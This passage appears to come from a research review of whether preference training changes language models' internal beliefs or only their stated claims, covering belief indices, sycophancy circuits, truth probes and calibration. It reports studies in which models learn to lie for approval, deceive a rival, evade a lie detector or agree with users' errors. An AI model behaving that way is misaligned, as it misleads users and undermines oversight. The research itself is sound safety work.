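| | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | r | BI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | true | true | true | false | false | false | 0.96 | 0.04 |
| Generous | true | true | true | true | true | false | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| Indifferent | false | true | true | true | true | false | 0 | 1 |
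| Inverted | false | false | false | true | true | true | −0.96 | 0.04 |

For the sincere model, the average beliefs are 0.8 and 0.2, σ is 0.311 and q is 0.5, so r = 0.6/0.311 × 0.5 = 0.96. The inverted model lies every time, so its r has the opposite sign, but its index is equally low because its claims still depend on its beliefs.

Approval training raised the index by 0.285 on the shop scenarios (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355), but this may not mean that indifference rose. The generous model claims that a statement is true whenever its belief exceeds a low threshold, such as 0.15. Its claims depend entirely on its beliefs, yet its index is far higher than the sincere model's. A lower threshold for saying "yes" can therefore produce such a rise, and the log-odds suggest that the shop training mostly lowered this threshold.

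A rise in the index also can't show on its own whether training changed the model's beliefs or its rule for reporting them. The sincere model answers "true" when its belief is above 0.5. If all six of its beliefs rise by 2 in log-odds, five of them end up above 0.5, and the model makes the same claims as the generous one. Its index rises from 0.04 to 0.22, although its reporting rule hasn't changed.

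The index is even harder to interpret outside the shop. On a set of consultancy scenarios with no approval training involved, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.952 and GPT-4o 0.987, both close to the maximum. But this test used only drawbacks that the prompt stated outright, such as an investment fund's high risks. If a model believes nearly all of them, its beliefs hardly vary, and the correlation will be low even if the model is honest.

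### Confused or uncommitted?

Liang and colleagues conclude that approval training makes a model less committed to reporting the truth, more than it confuses the model about what is true. Their best evidence is a chart that groups statements by how strongly the model believes them and plots how often it claims the statements in each group. After training, the model claims statements more often overall, and the increase is greatest where its belief is low. This is better evidence than the index because, if training had only raised the model's beliefs, the model would still claim statements at each level of belief as often as before. So training changed the model's rule for reporting its beliefs, as far as their measure of belief can be trusted.

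The chart can't show whether the beliefs changed as well. Suppose the model considers a feature unlikely in each of 100 products but claims it for 10 of them. Training then raises its belief for 40 of the products, which move to a higher group, and the model claims the feature for 30 of the remaining 60. The low-belief group's claim rate rises from 10% to 50%. The rate would also be 50% if no beliefs had changed and the model now claimed the feature for 50 of the original 100. Telling these cases apart requires comparing the model's belief about each product before and after training.

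The measure of belief also has weaknesses. The researchers ask the model whether an option has the feature, offer "1) Yes" and "2) No", and treat the first-token probability as its belief, but that probability already reflects the reporting rule. They acknowledge that token probabilities may not capture all of a model's uncertainty. Strictly, then, their result shows that the model answers differently in a sales conversation and in a quiz, much as MASK compares answers with and without pressure. The quiz also has no "unspecified" option, so the model has to guess when the table doesn't mention the feature, which is the condition in which false positive claims rose most. The judge of the claims did have an "uncertain" category, but the index can't represent it because y takes only two values.

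A more basic limitation is that the facts are in the prompt. The chatbot can read the features from the table, so the belief question tests reading rather than memory. Training also couldn't have taught the models anything lasting about a particular product, because Option B might have a quick-start button in one scenario and lack it in the next. At most, training could have taught them a general assumption, such as that products usually have whatever the customer asks for. The experiment doesn't show whether rewarding a false claim about the Great Wall would change what a model has stored about it.

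Models handle the two kinds of fact differently. Sutradhar and Roger found that their model, trained to absorb facts from its prompt, did worst on events too recent for its training data, because it tended to attribute them to the prompt instead of treating them as its own knowledge. A model also has no earlier view of an imaginary shop's stock, which may make it easier to keep the table's contents separate from its sales talk.

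The earlier shop paper offers a little evidence about stored facts. Liang and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B on general benchmarks after training it only on shopping conversations. Its average accuracy on hallucination tests fell from 0.44 to 0.43, and its sycophancy score rose from 0.685 to 0.700. Changes this small suggest the training did no broad damage to the model's general knowledge. But these scores again measure only the model's answers, and the training had not rewarded false answers to any of those questions.

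### Probes on models trained to deceive

Applying a truth probe to the shop models before and after training would avoid the problems with the quiz. The closest experiments used probes on models that had learned to deceive through training on other rewards.

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on simulated raters who prefer a lie to the truth about 73% of the time, as long as a lie detector doesn't catch it. The detector is a probe on the middle layer, and a lie is a reply that contradicts something in the prompt. With GRPO and a detector that caught only 57% of lies, 93% of the trained model's replies were lies. Nearly all of these lies scored below the detector's cutoff, but many still scored much higher than honest replies, so a lower cutoff would have caught them while raising more false alarms.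 The detector read the original model's activations as it processed the text of those replies. The scores therefore show that the lies remained recognizable to the original model, but they don't measure the trained model's internal estimates.

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, probed the trained model's internal states. The prompt gives Gemma-2-9B a secret value, 0 or 1, and training rewards the model for reporting it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. After training, the model answered the rival falsely in every test. A truth probe fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000, which suggests that the model still represented the true value. A probe fitted only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, but this doesn't show that the model had reversed its view of the truth. With allies, the true value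 and the rewarded answer are always the same, so the probe could have learned either one.

Two other models in the same study, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, learned to give the rival the same answer whatever the secret value was. This resembles the shop model's readiness to say "yes", and here too the probe fitted on both kinds of conversation recovered the true value perfectly. Anyone fitting a probe to the shop models should therefore include examples in which the chatbot's answer doesn't match whether the feature is present.

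Jayabahu's result supports the view that a reward for false answers can leave the truth readable inside a model, but it shares the main weakness of the shop experiment. The secret value is in the prompt, so the probe may be reading a retained copy of it. In a version of the game where the models had to work the value out, none of them deceived reliably, so this harder case went untested. The models were also rewarded for deceiving an opponent rather than for pleasing a user.

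None of this covers the shop's unspecified features, where the honest answer is "I don't know". Bottman and Oblomkov describe a 2026 experiment on a similar problem, in which supervised fine-tuning damaged a model's ability to give that answer. Probes fitted on the base model could still separate the questions it could answer from those it could not when applied unchanged to the fine-tuned model. If approval training works the same way, a probe could still detect from the shop model's activations that the quick-start button is unspecified, even while the model tells the customer that the button is there.

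## Does a sycophantic model register that the user is wrong?

In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues reported that larger language models are more sycophantic. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found one cause in preference training data, in which people's choices were biased toward answers that agreed with them. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes both findings, and *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) adds that sycophancy increased with RLHF in Sharma's work.

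Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, compared Mistral-7B with Zephyr-7B, a descendant trained with DPO, and found 3.6 times as much sycophancy in Zephyr. Zephyr's developers also gave it supervised fine-tuning, so DPO may not account for all of the increase.

Models can be sycophantic without preference training, though. Wang and colleagues gave seven models of about 7 billion weights the multiple-choice questions of MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, and had the user suggest a wrong answer ("I believe the right answer is B"). The models picked the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, with rates from 46.6% to 95.1%. When the user also claimed to be a beginner in the subject, agreement averaged 69% in the three models without "Instruct" in their names (OPT, Pythia and Falcon) and 58% in the four with it. The models differ in too many other ways for this gap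 to show that tuning lowers agreement. Text prediction alone could produce the agreement, because a letter that has just appeared in the prompt is a likely one to come next.

### The same attention heads in two tasks

If a user believes that the capital of Australia is Sydney and the model agrees, the model may fail to distinguish this claim from a correct one, or it may register the error and agree anyway. Pandey argues that it registers the error, based on twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights.

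The argument starts from attention heads, of which Gemma-2-2B has 208 and the largest models in the study have 5,120. Pandey looked for the heads that matter most in two tasks:

1. In the sycophancy task, the user says "I believe the answer to [a trivia question] is X. Am I correct?" Half of the prompts contain a wrong answer and half a right one.
2. For each head, Pandey averaged the output at the last token of the prompt over the wrong-user prompts and over the right-user prompts, and measured the size of the difference. A head whose output doesn't depend on whether the user is right scores near zero.
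3. Pandey repeated the measurement on different trivia questions with no user's opinion, in the form "Is the following true or false?"
4. Each task then has a ranking of heads, and the overlap between the tops of the two rankings is the result of interest. The length of each list is the square root of the number of heads, rounded up.

For Gemma-2-2B, the lists had 15 heads each and shared 13, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the overlap ranged from 40% in Phi-4 to 87% in Gemma-2-2B, with a median of 67%. Some of this overlap is ordinary reuse of heads, since unrelated tasks about sentiment and topic also overlapped at four to seven times the chance rate. Tasks about correctness overlapped at 12 to 25 times the chance rate.

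Pandey also traced connections between attention heads in Gemma-2-2B and Phi-4 by replacing what one head passes to another with its value from a prompt where the claim was right. The importance of each connection in the sycophancy task correlated at about 0.99 with its importance in the true-or-false task. A few connections accounted for nearly all of the effect, so the correlation mostly means that the same few mattered in both tasks.

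Setting the output of the shared heads to zero raised the share of wrong users that Gemma-2-2B agreed with from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on true-or-false questions went from 69% to 70%. So in this model, the heads reduce agreement, and the model's judgment of isolated statements doesn't depend on them. In the Great Wall example, removing their output resembles lowering a, the weight of the internal estimate in the answer, without changing the estimate t.

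This result is in tension with the claim that the model detects falsehood in these heads. If the information that a statement was false existed only there, silencing them would have ruined the true-or-false answers too. The information must also be available elsewhere in the model, and the shared heads seem to matter mainly for applying it when a user asks for confirmation.

### What the preserved accuracy is worth

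Pandey reports that two more models preserved their accuracy. Qwen2.5-32B went from 68.5% to 67.5%, which is decent support. Qwen3-8B stayed at 50%, which is what guessing between two possible answers would score if half of the statements were true. Pandey doesn't state the balance, but an even split is likely because every question came with a right and a wrong answer. In that case, Qwen3-8B was already at chance, so its unchanged score isn't evidence of preserved accuracy.

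Qwen3-8B may have been saying "yes" or "true" to everything, which would produce all of these numbers. It agreed with 100% of wrong users and, in a separate test, with every contested opinion. Silencing its shared heads lowered its sycophancy by 61 points, the opposite of the effect in Gemma-2-2B. So even within the study, shared heads don't generally protect models from agreeing with errors.

A second problem is that the measurement is taken at the last token of the prompt, just before the answer. Gemma-2-2B corrects 72% of wrong users, so prompts with wrong users mostly lead to "no" and prompts with right users mostly lead to "yes". A head could therefore score highly by helping to write the verdict. Pandey found that the shared direction in Gemma promotes words such as "neither" and "nothing" at one end and "yep" and "agreed" at the other. The unchanged true-or-false accuracy is evidence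 against this explanation, because a model that had lost its means of saying "false" should have dropped toward 50%. But it is still unclear how much of the overlap comes from noticing an error and how much comes from voicing one.

The paper's title also claims more than its probes can show. Pandey fitted a probe to separate prompts in which the user was wrong from prompts in which the user was right, regardless of how the model replied. The claim needs to be tested on the prompts where the model gave in. Suppose a probe had an AUROC of 0.98 for wrong users whom the model corrects and 0.5 for wrong users with whom it agrees. If the model gives in to 28% of wrong users, the overall AUROC is still high, at 0.72 × 0.98 + 0.28 × 0.5 = 0.85, although the probe does no better than chance when the model gives in.

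Pandey tested the probes on bare true and false statements, with no user to agree with. The probes scored 0.83 to 0.85 in three models and 0.61 in the smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Ying and colleagues had labelled the narrower set of cases in which a model dropped its own answer for the user's, and their truth probes did much worse on these in chat models. Pandey attributes the gap to probes that pick up quirks of one task's format. A simpler explanation is that Pandey labelled whether the user was wrong, while Ying and colleagues labelled whether the model gave in.

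### Training that reduced sycophancy

Pandey then asked whether the shared heads survive training that changes how often a model agrees. Llama-3.3-70B has the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B and differs only in its post-training, according to Pandey. Pandey also used DPO to train Mistral-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B directly against sycophancy.

| Model and change | Sycophancy | Internal measure | Before | After |
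|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, version 3.1 to 3.3 | 39% to 3.5% | Heads shared by the two tasks, out of 72 | 57 | 51 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, DPO | 28% to 2% | AUROC of the sycophancy probe on bare statements | 0.844 | 0.836 |
| Gemma-2-2B, DPO | 52% to 28% | AUROC of the sycophancy probe on bare statements | 0.674 | 0.648 |

In the Llama pair, most of the shared heads remained while sycophancy fell tenfold. Pandey also removed the activation direction that separates prompts where the user is wrong from prompts where the user is right. Agreement with wrong users then rose by 10.5 points in the older model and 27 points in the newer one, so the newer model seems to rely more on that direction when it disagrees. That would be a change in the reporting rule, which would give the estimate more weight.

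The evidence about the heads is weaker at this size. Replacing the outputs of all 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B with their averages raised sycophancy by only 3.5 points, which Pandey couldn't distinguish from the effect of doing the same to random heads. Pandey attributes this to large models having spare routes for the same information. That's plausible, but if so, a list of shared heads is little help in working out what a 70-billion-weight model depends on. The list also can't show whether the model's view of any particular fact has changed.

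The DPO experiment has better controls. It used 1,000 preference pairs built from trivia questions. The pairs were balanced between users who were wrong, where the preferred answer corrected them, and users who were right, where it agreed. Without that balance, the model could have learned to contradict every user. A sham version, which used the same prompts but shuffled the preferred and rejected answers, changed the AUROC by at most 0.002. Pandey decided in advance to treat changes of up to 0.05 as no change, and both models stayed within that limit.

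The limit is generous for Gemma, because its probe started only 0.174 above guessing and a fall of 0.026 is 15% of that margin. The test statements also differed from the trivia in the training data. That is a sensible way to avoid leakage, but it means the experiment can't detect whether the model's estimate of a fact changed when that fact came up in training. Pandey also didn't specify whether the probe was frozen or refit. The training adjusted only part of the attention weights, which limited how much it could change the model.

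A larger reservation is that this DPO rewarded true answers. It did not push the model toward a false view of the facts, so a stable probe is to be expected. The result shows that developers can cut sycophancy in small models without a large change in what a probe reads, but not whether training that *raises* sycophancy also leaves the estimates unchanged. The only evidence here on that question is the comparison of Mistral with Zephyr. The correlation between the two tasks' head rankings was 0.846 in Mistral and 0.848 in Zephyr, which suggests that the tasks share heads to a similar degree in both models but doesn't show whether the estimates changed.

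### A preference for the right answer that never forms

Wang and colleagues looked at the answer as it forms. They applied the logit lens at every layer to get a score for each of the four options, A to D, and rescaled the scores:

DS(x) = (l_x − lowest l) / (highest l − lowest l),

where l_x is the lens's score for option x. If the scores are 2, 5, 1 and 3, option B gets 1, D gets 0.5, A gets 0.25 and C gets 0. They computed this for the correct option and for the user's wrong one, with and without the user's opinion in the prompt.

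Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct showed no clear preference between the two options in the first ten layers, with or without a user opinion in the prompt. Around layers 16 to 19, it developed a preference for the correct answer when the prompt contained no opinion. When the prompt did contain one, its preference moved toward the user's answer and, in the paper's words, it "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct showed the same pattern a few layers later.

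This is different from registering an error and then overriding it. Wang and colleagues also describe an override, concluding that opinions suppress learned knowledge in the later layers. But their layer-by-layer scores fit the weaker description better, because a preference that never became strong leaves little to override.

They also swapped activations between the two prompts to show that the late layers cause the agreement. Inserting the activation from the prompt without an opinion cut Llama's sycophancy by 36%, and the reverse swap raised it to 47%. But they made the swap at layer 32 of 32, where the answer is almost decided, so it came close to replacing the answer itself and is weak evidence that the late layers cause the agreement.

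The decision score also has limits. Like any logit-lens measure, it can miss an estimate that the model never expresses. The rescaling gives the leading option a 1 whether it leads by a little or a lot. The curves also average over the questions, including those where the model resisted the user and those it could not have answered anyway.

Pandey ran a related analysis and took it as a sign that smaller models detect an error and then override it. The analysis compares the lens's log-odds at each layer between prompts where the model resisted a wrong user and prompts where it gave in. In Gemma-2-2B, the gap between the two groups peaked at layer 19 of 26, at more than twice its final size, and in Mistral-7B it also peaked before the end. In Llama-3.1-70B, it grew until the last layer. But if the smaller models had first leaned toward the right answer in both groups and yielded late in one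 of them, the gap should have been small in the middle layers and largest at the end. A large gap in the middle suggests that the prompts on which the model gave in were already different by then, which is closer to Wang and colleagues' account.

### Can both findings hold?

Both findings can hold if a user's opinion shifts the model's estimates for as long as it is in the conversation. On the log-odds scale of the Great Wall example, take a false claim with t = −2 and a true claim with t = +2, and suppose that a user asserting either claim adds 3. The false claim is now at +1, a probability of 73%, and the true one at +5, or 99%. The true claim still scores higher, so a probe that compares wrong users with right users separates them perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. Yet the model now rates the false claim as probably true, and its preferences will match what Wang and colleagues describe.

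Every prompt that Pandey used to measure sycophancy contains a user's opinion, so a ranking among those prompts can't reveal a shift that affects all of them. One could detect such a shift by fitting a probe and its cutoff on bare statements, then applying both unchanged to the same claims when a user asserts them. Prompts can cause a similar shift. Slocum and colleagues found that a truth probe usually classified a false claim as true when the system prompt contained arguments for it.

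In the four-change model, this is the cue-dependent estimate, which is wrong only while the user's opinion is in the conversation. The evidence doesn't rule out plain flattery, because the lens may have detected only the answer the language model was preparing to give.

Part of such a shift could be reasonable if the model is treating the opinion as evidence, in which case it should give more weight to an expert's opinion. Wang and colleagues varied the claimed expertise and whether the opinion was the user's ("I believe") or somebody else's ("they believe"). These are the shares of questions on which the four instruction-tuned models chose the wrong answer that the prompt endorsed.

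| Model | User, beginner | User, expert | Third person, beginner | Third person, expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.0% | 39.5% | 23.5% | 34.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7% | 45.8% | 23.9% | 35.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 62.6% | 61.9% | 39.5% | 45.5% |
| OLMoE | 77.9% | 77.8% | 51.4% | 60.6% |

Users' claims of expertise made almost no difference to how often the models agreed with them. To explain this, Wang and colleagues compared late-layer activations in the Llama and Qwen models for users who called themselves beginners, intermediates or experts. The activations largely overlapped, and the researchers conclude that models don't represent a user's expertise. But when the opinion came from a third person, all four models followed an expert more often than a beginner, by 6 to 11 points. When it came from the user, agreement was higher throughout, and expertise made no difference or slightly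 lowered it. So these models can treat an opinion as evidence, and their deference to users seems to involve something more. The three models without instruction tuning showed no consistent effect of expertise in the third person.

### When reasoning models give in

The models discussed so far answered immediately. A reasoning model first writes out a chain of thought, during which a preference can form and then change. In *Sycophantic Anchors*, Duszenko (2026) studied four reasoning models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. In each five-turn conversation, the user described some personal stake or uncertainty and finally suggested a wrong answer to a school science question. Duszenko kept only questions that the model answered correctly in more than half of ten neutral attempts, so ignorance is unlikely to explain why a model agreed with the user.

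To find where the agreement came from, Duszenko cut the reasoning off at each sentence and let the model finish it 20 times. If 16 of the 20 continuations reach the right answer when they start just before a sentence, but only 5 of 20 do when they start just after it, that sentence lowers accuracy by 55 points, from 80% to 25%. Duszenko calls a sentence that lowers accuracy by at least 50 points a sycophantic anchor. In the Llama-based model, 87% of the sycophantic answers contained one, usually early in the reasoning, while only 13% of the correct answers contained a sentence that raised accuracy by that much.

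In one conversation, the question was what happens at the boundaries of tectonic plates. The right answer was earthquakes and volcanoes, but the user, whose grandmother's village had been destroyed by a tsunami, suggested tidal waves and sedimentation. For four sentences, the model clearly favoured the right answer. In the fifth, it mentioned the village and switched to favouring the user's answer, and the log of the ratio of the right answer's probability to the user's fell from +5.4 to −2.4.

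Duszenko also trained probes to predict these sentences. Their accuracy was 55% to 68% at the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, and 73% to 78% at the anchor itself. Duszenko concludes that the agreement builds up during the reasoning and isn't determined by the prompt. Accuracy does rise, but 68% is already some way above guessing, and a linear probe on one token can easily miss a tendency that is already there. The probes may also have relied on the text more than on any hidden state. Compared with a classifier that used only the words, the probe was clearly more accurate for the Llama-based model (91.9% against 76.7%), about as accurate for the two Qwen-based ones and less accurate for Falcon.

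In the Llama-based model, 41% of the anchor sentences were plausible but wrong arguments for the user's answer. Once the model has written such an argument, its later layers and later sentences build on text that makes the false answer look right. A response could therefore begin as deference and end as something close to a sincere error.

### More than one kind of sycophancy

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) separated three behaviours that can all be called sycophancy: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true claim and praising the user. They used sums and simple facts that the model reliably got right when asked neutrally. It had to answer correctly in at least 80% of 50 attempts and rate the right answer at least 2.7 times as probable as the next best. They wrote the model's replies themselves, such as "I think 18 − 12 = 5" to a user who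 had claimed this, and computed a direction in activation space for each behaviour.

In Qwen3-30B, the directions for agreeing with a user who is right and agreeing with one who is wrong were almost identical in the early layers, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. By layer 25 the similarity had fallen to 0.07. The direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to both in every layer. Adding the direction for agreeing with a mistaken user raised that behaviour by 16.6 points on average across layers and changed the other two behaviours by about one point. On harder questions where the model already gave in half the time, steering changed its agreement by only 3 to 5 points. The directions were arranged similarly in four other models with 4 to 70 billion weights.

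The split between true and false agreement means that the model's activations differ between endorsing a truth and endorsing a falsehood, even though both replies repeat the user's claim. This favours the view that the model registers the user's error. But the researchers wrote the false replies, and the unsteered model almost never produced one on these questions. The experiment therefore shows that a model registers the falsehood of a sycophantic answer when reading it, but a model persuaded to write one may be in a different state.

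Jain and colleagues classify agreement by its motive instead of by whether it is correct. They gave Gemma-2-9B-it 948 situations involving social pressure, each under a neutral prompt and under three personas with different motives for agreeing (warmth, winning approval and avoiding conflict). From layer 14 onward, probes separated the personas perfectly, while a classifier that saw only the replies was right 57.8% of the time. The perfect separation is less surprising because the prompts contained different instructions. Without personas, situations designed to induce each motive were still 96.7% separable, but their texts also differ, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may be detecting those differences.

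They also report that the neutral model is closest to the conflict-avoiding persona, and suggest that RLHF caused this. They tested only one model and no base version of it, so that remains a guess. According to the abstract, each motive has distinct attention circuitry, but in the detailed findings the motives largely share a set of heads, and only warmth has specialized ones. The better-supported conclusion is that two models with the same sycophancy score may agree for different internal reasons, so a finding about correcting trivia shouldn't be extended to flattery or peacemaking.

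### When there is no fact to know

Many sycophantic replies concern opinions, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, that are neither true nor false, so an internal estimate of truth doesn't apply to them. Pandey included such claims and found that, in five models, agreeing with opinions involved many of the same heads as agreeing with errors. However, the direction the heads wrote was close to perpendicular to the one for factual correctness, with a cosine similarity below 0.14. Silencing the heads pushed Gemma-2-2B slightly toward agreement and Llama-3.3-70B slightly away from it. These results show no sign of a "the user is wrong" signal for matters of taste.

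One could still say that a model knows better in some of these cases. Praise often implies claims that can be checked. For example, calling a student's essay excellent suggests that its argument holds together and its sources exist, and the model may consider those claims unlikely. In other cases, the context sets the standard. Vennemeyer and colleagues had the user introduce themselves as a mathematics professor at Caltech, so calling them brilliant for working out 18 − 12 could only be flattery, though the same praise might be fair for a five-year-old.

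Where neither helps, we have to compare the model's response with its other behaviour. If a model praises an essay to its author but ranks the same essay last in an anonymous comparison, the ranking contains a judgment that the praise left out, much as the medical decisions that Yamin and colleagues studied contained information missing from the stated probabilities. The ranking is also an output that training may have shaped, but the anonymous comparison has no author to please. With pizza, even this comparison may not help. A model that tells one user that pineapple belongs on pizza and another that it doesn't has contradicted itself without going against an estimate in either conversation.

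## Does training damage inner confidence or only stated confidence?

Training can change how confidently a model makes a claim as well as which claims it makes. Suppose a model's answer about the dose of a medicine has a 60% chance of being right, but the model states 95% confidence. Training may have distorted only the stated number, or it may also have damaged the computation that tracks how uncertain the answer is.

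### What calibration measures

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort N answers into bins by confidence, typically ten, and compute

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, accuracy_b is the share of them that are correct and confidence_b is their average confidence. Here is the calculation for ten invented answers.

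| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Gap between accuracy and confidence | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 | 4 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 70% | 3 | 2 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 2 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

This model got six of the ten right, and its ECE is 0.16. If its stated confidence had been 60% on every answer, its ECE would have been 0, but users could not have used that confidence to tell which answers to trust. At 100% on every answer, its ECE would have been 0.40, the same as its error rate.

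AUROC detects the difference that ECE misses. It is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.79 for the answers in the table and 0.5 for a model that always gives the same number. If a model has a high ECE and a high AUROC, its confidence still helps separate correct answers from wrong ones, and a simple rescaling could make the numbers usable. Rescaling can't recover that information when the AUROC is 0.5, at least from that measure of the model's confidence.

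### Four readings of confidence

Researchers read a model's confidence in four main ways, and the readings can disagree.

- **Answer-token probability** is the probability the model gives to the words of its answer. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) points out that this reflects how likely the text is, which differs from how likely the answer is to be correct. A model that splits its probability between "Paris" and "The capital is Paris" looks unsure of a fact it knows.
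- **Agreement among samples** comes from asking the same question many times. If 14 of 20 answers match, the confidence is 70%. A model that repeats a popular myth every time scores 100%.
- **A stated percentage** is the number the model writes when someone asks how sure it is. It is an assertion, so the reporting rule shapes it directly.
- **A probe** predicts from the model's activations whether its answer is right.

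Many papers, including *Confidence Under the Hood* (2024), call the answer-token probability "internal confidence". That paper measures how closely a model's stated certainty correlates with its token probabilities. But a token probability is also an output, as the Great Wall example showed, so a mismatch between it and the stated certainty may be a mismatch between two kinds of report. A correlation also misses a distortion that applies uniformly to every stated number, as do Yamin and colleagues' tests.

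### Confidence before and after post-training

Early work suggested that language models can, to some extent, estimate their own reliability. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues prompted models to output "true" or "false" and used the probabilities of those words to measure confidence (as described in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report compared the model before and after post-training. The base model's confidence matched its accuracy well, and post-training weakened the match.

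Later comparisons of open models mostly agree. In *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?*, Oh and Hwang (2024) varied the models, tasks, calibration measures and methods of extracting confidence from the models. They first found no consistent trade-off between alignment and calibration, but under stricter conditions alignment harmed calibration every time.

*On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) examined the stages of training separately. Supervised instruction tuning significantly damaged calibration, and the damage was greater with longer training or poorly distributed synthetic data. RLHF afterward, for up to three passes through the data, had little further effect. This doesn't show that preference training is harmless, because a model that is already poorly calibrated has less calibration left to damage.

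These results concern confidence read from outputs, and the choice of output matters. According to Damani and colleagues' survey, Tian and colleagues found in 2023 that the percentages stated by RLHF models were better calibrated than the probabilities the models gave their answers. In such a model, the token probability would be the distorted measure of inner confidence, not the stated percentage. A more useful experiment would compare stated percentages, token probabilities and probe readings from one model before and after preference training alone.

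### Entropy neurons

One possible cause of the change in token probabilities is a small group of units near the output, called entropy neurons. They have large weights but hardly favour one token over another. They affect the final rescaling of the activations, which shrinks or stretches all the token scores together. For example, if two answers have scores of 2 and 0, their probabilities are 88% and 12%. If an entropy neuron halves both scores, the probabilities become 73% and 27%, but the first answer is still the more likely one. Post-training could therefore make a model more confident in its answers by altering only these neurons.

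Du and colleagues compared entropy neurons in the base and post-trained versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. To identify these neurons, they took the quarter of neurons in the last layer with the largest output weights, then picked the ten whose direct effect varied least across the vocabulary. In each of the five comparisons, the base and post-trained models shared at least eight of the ten neurons. The properties of the shared neurons changed by less than 1% on average in four comparisons and by about 2% in the fifth. They conclude that entropy neurons can't explain why post-trained models differ from base models in confidence.

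This rules out one simple explanation, that post-training replaces the neurons or rewrites their output weights. But Du and colleagues didn't compare how strongly the neurons fire on the same text before and after post-training. Firing strength depends on activations from earlier layers, which training can change without changing the neurons' output weights.

### Losing the ability to say "I don't know"

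The clearest evidence that inner confidence stays intact comes from models that stop saying they don't know. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) describes how supervised fine-tuning causes this. When the training facts appeared rarely or never in pretraining, the model still has to produce the labelled answers, so it learns to answer questions even when it doesn't know the answers.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, produced this failure deliberately and looked inside the model. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions that require combining several pieces of information, and its willingness to admit ignorance fell sharply. They then ran two tests:

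1. They trained the damaged model on examples of admitting ignorance. Its honesty rebounded after only 60 gradient updates, which would be surprisingly few if it had to relearn the limits of its knowledge from scratch.
2. They used logistic-regression probes to separate answerable from unanswerable questions in FalseQA, a set that contains questions with false premises. Probes refit on the damaged model did well at every layer. Frozen probes also kept high AUROCs.

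Shi and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning left the model's awareness of its limits intact and damaged only how the model expressed it. In the Great Wall example, this would mean that the model kept the same estimate but changed its rule for reporting it.

The probe result is weaker than it looks, because the text of a question is the same before and after fine-tuning. A question with a false premise often contains an odd combination of words, and a probe that detects odd combinations would keep working after almost any fine-tuning, even if the model had stopped tracking what it knows. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) found reason to worry about this in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, which tested probes for unanswerable questions on six open models. The probes transferred well between datasets whose questions were unanswerable for the same reason, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.97 for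 mathematics problems with missing information. Probes trained on questions that nobody can answer transferred poorly to those problems, although this gap shrank when the researchers controlled for wording. In conversations of several turns, probes for detecting when a question had become answerable did no better than a classifier that only counted words.

A harder test of Shi and colleagues' conclusion would use ordinary questions, some of which the model could answer before fine-tuning and some of which it could not. The wording would then no longer mark a question as unanswerable, though a rare name might still give a hint.

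Their repair offers some independent support. It restores selected neurons to their values from before the fine-tuning and adjusts them to fit with the rest. The repair used 256 examples and changed about 20% of the weights. It raised the average F1 score for recognizing unanswerable questions from 52% to 73%, while accuracy on HotpotQA stayed about the same. But restoring the same number of randomly chosen neurons, with the same adjustment, raised the score to 65%, about two thirds of the improvement. The damage therefore seems to extend beyond a few neurons for expressing honesty. The experiment also provides little evidence about preference training, since the damage came from supervised fine-tuning on a model that had already been through Meta's post-training.

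### When only the right answer earns a reward

Outcome-based reinforcement learning encourages models to sound certain. If a checker awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance.

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B in this way, using a version of GRPO and 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with eight paragraphs, and the researchers deliberately made many questions uncertain by removing one or both of the two paragraphs needed to answer them. After training, they asked the model to give a confidence figure with its answers, something the training had never required.

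Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, and the ECE of the stated confidence fell from 0.53 to 0.37, probably only because the model was right more often. The trained model's ECE equals its error rate, and its AUROC was 0.50. A model that claimed to be almost 100% sure of every answer would get the same ECE and AUROC. On six other tasks, where accuracy barely changed, the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46, which again equals the error rate.

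The base model's stated confidence was almost as useless, with an AUROC of 0.54 on HotpotQA, so training had little to damage there. Comparing different measures of the trained model's confidence in the same answers is more interesting.

| Reading of the trained model's answers | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
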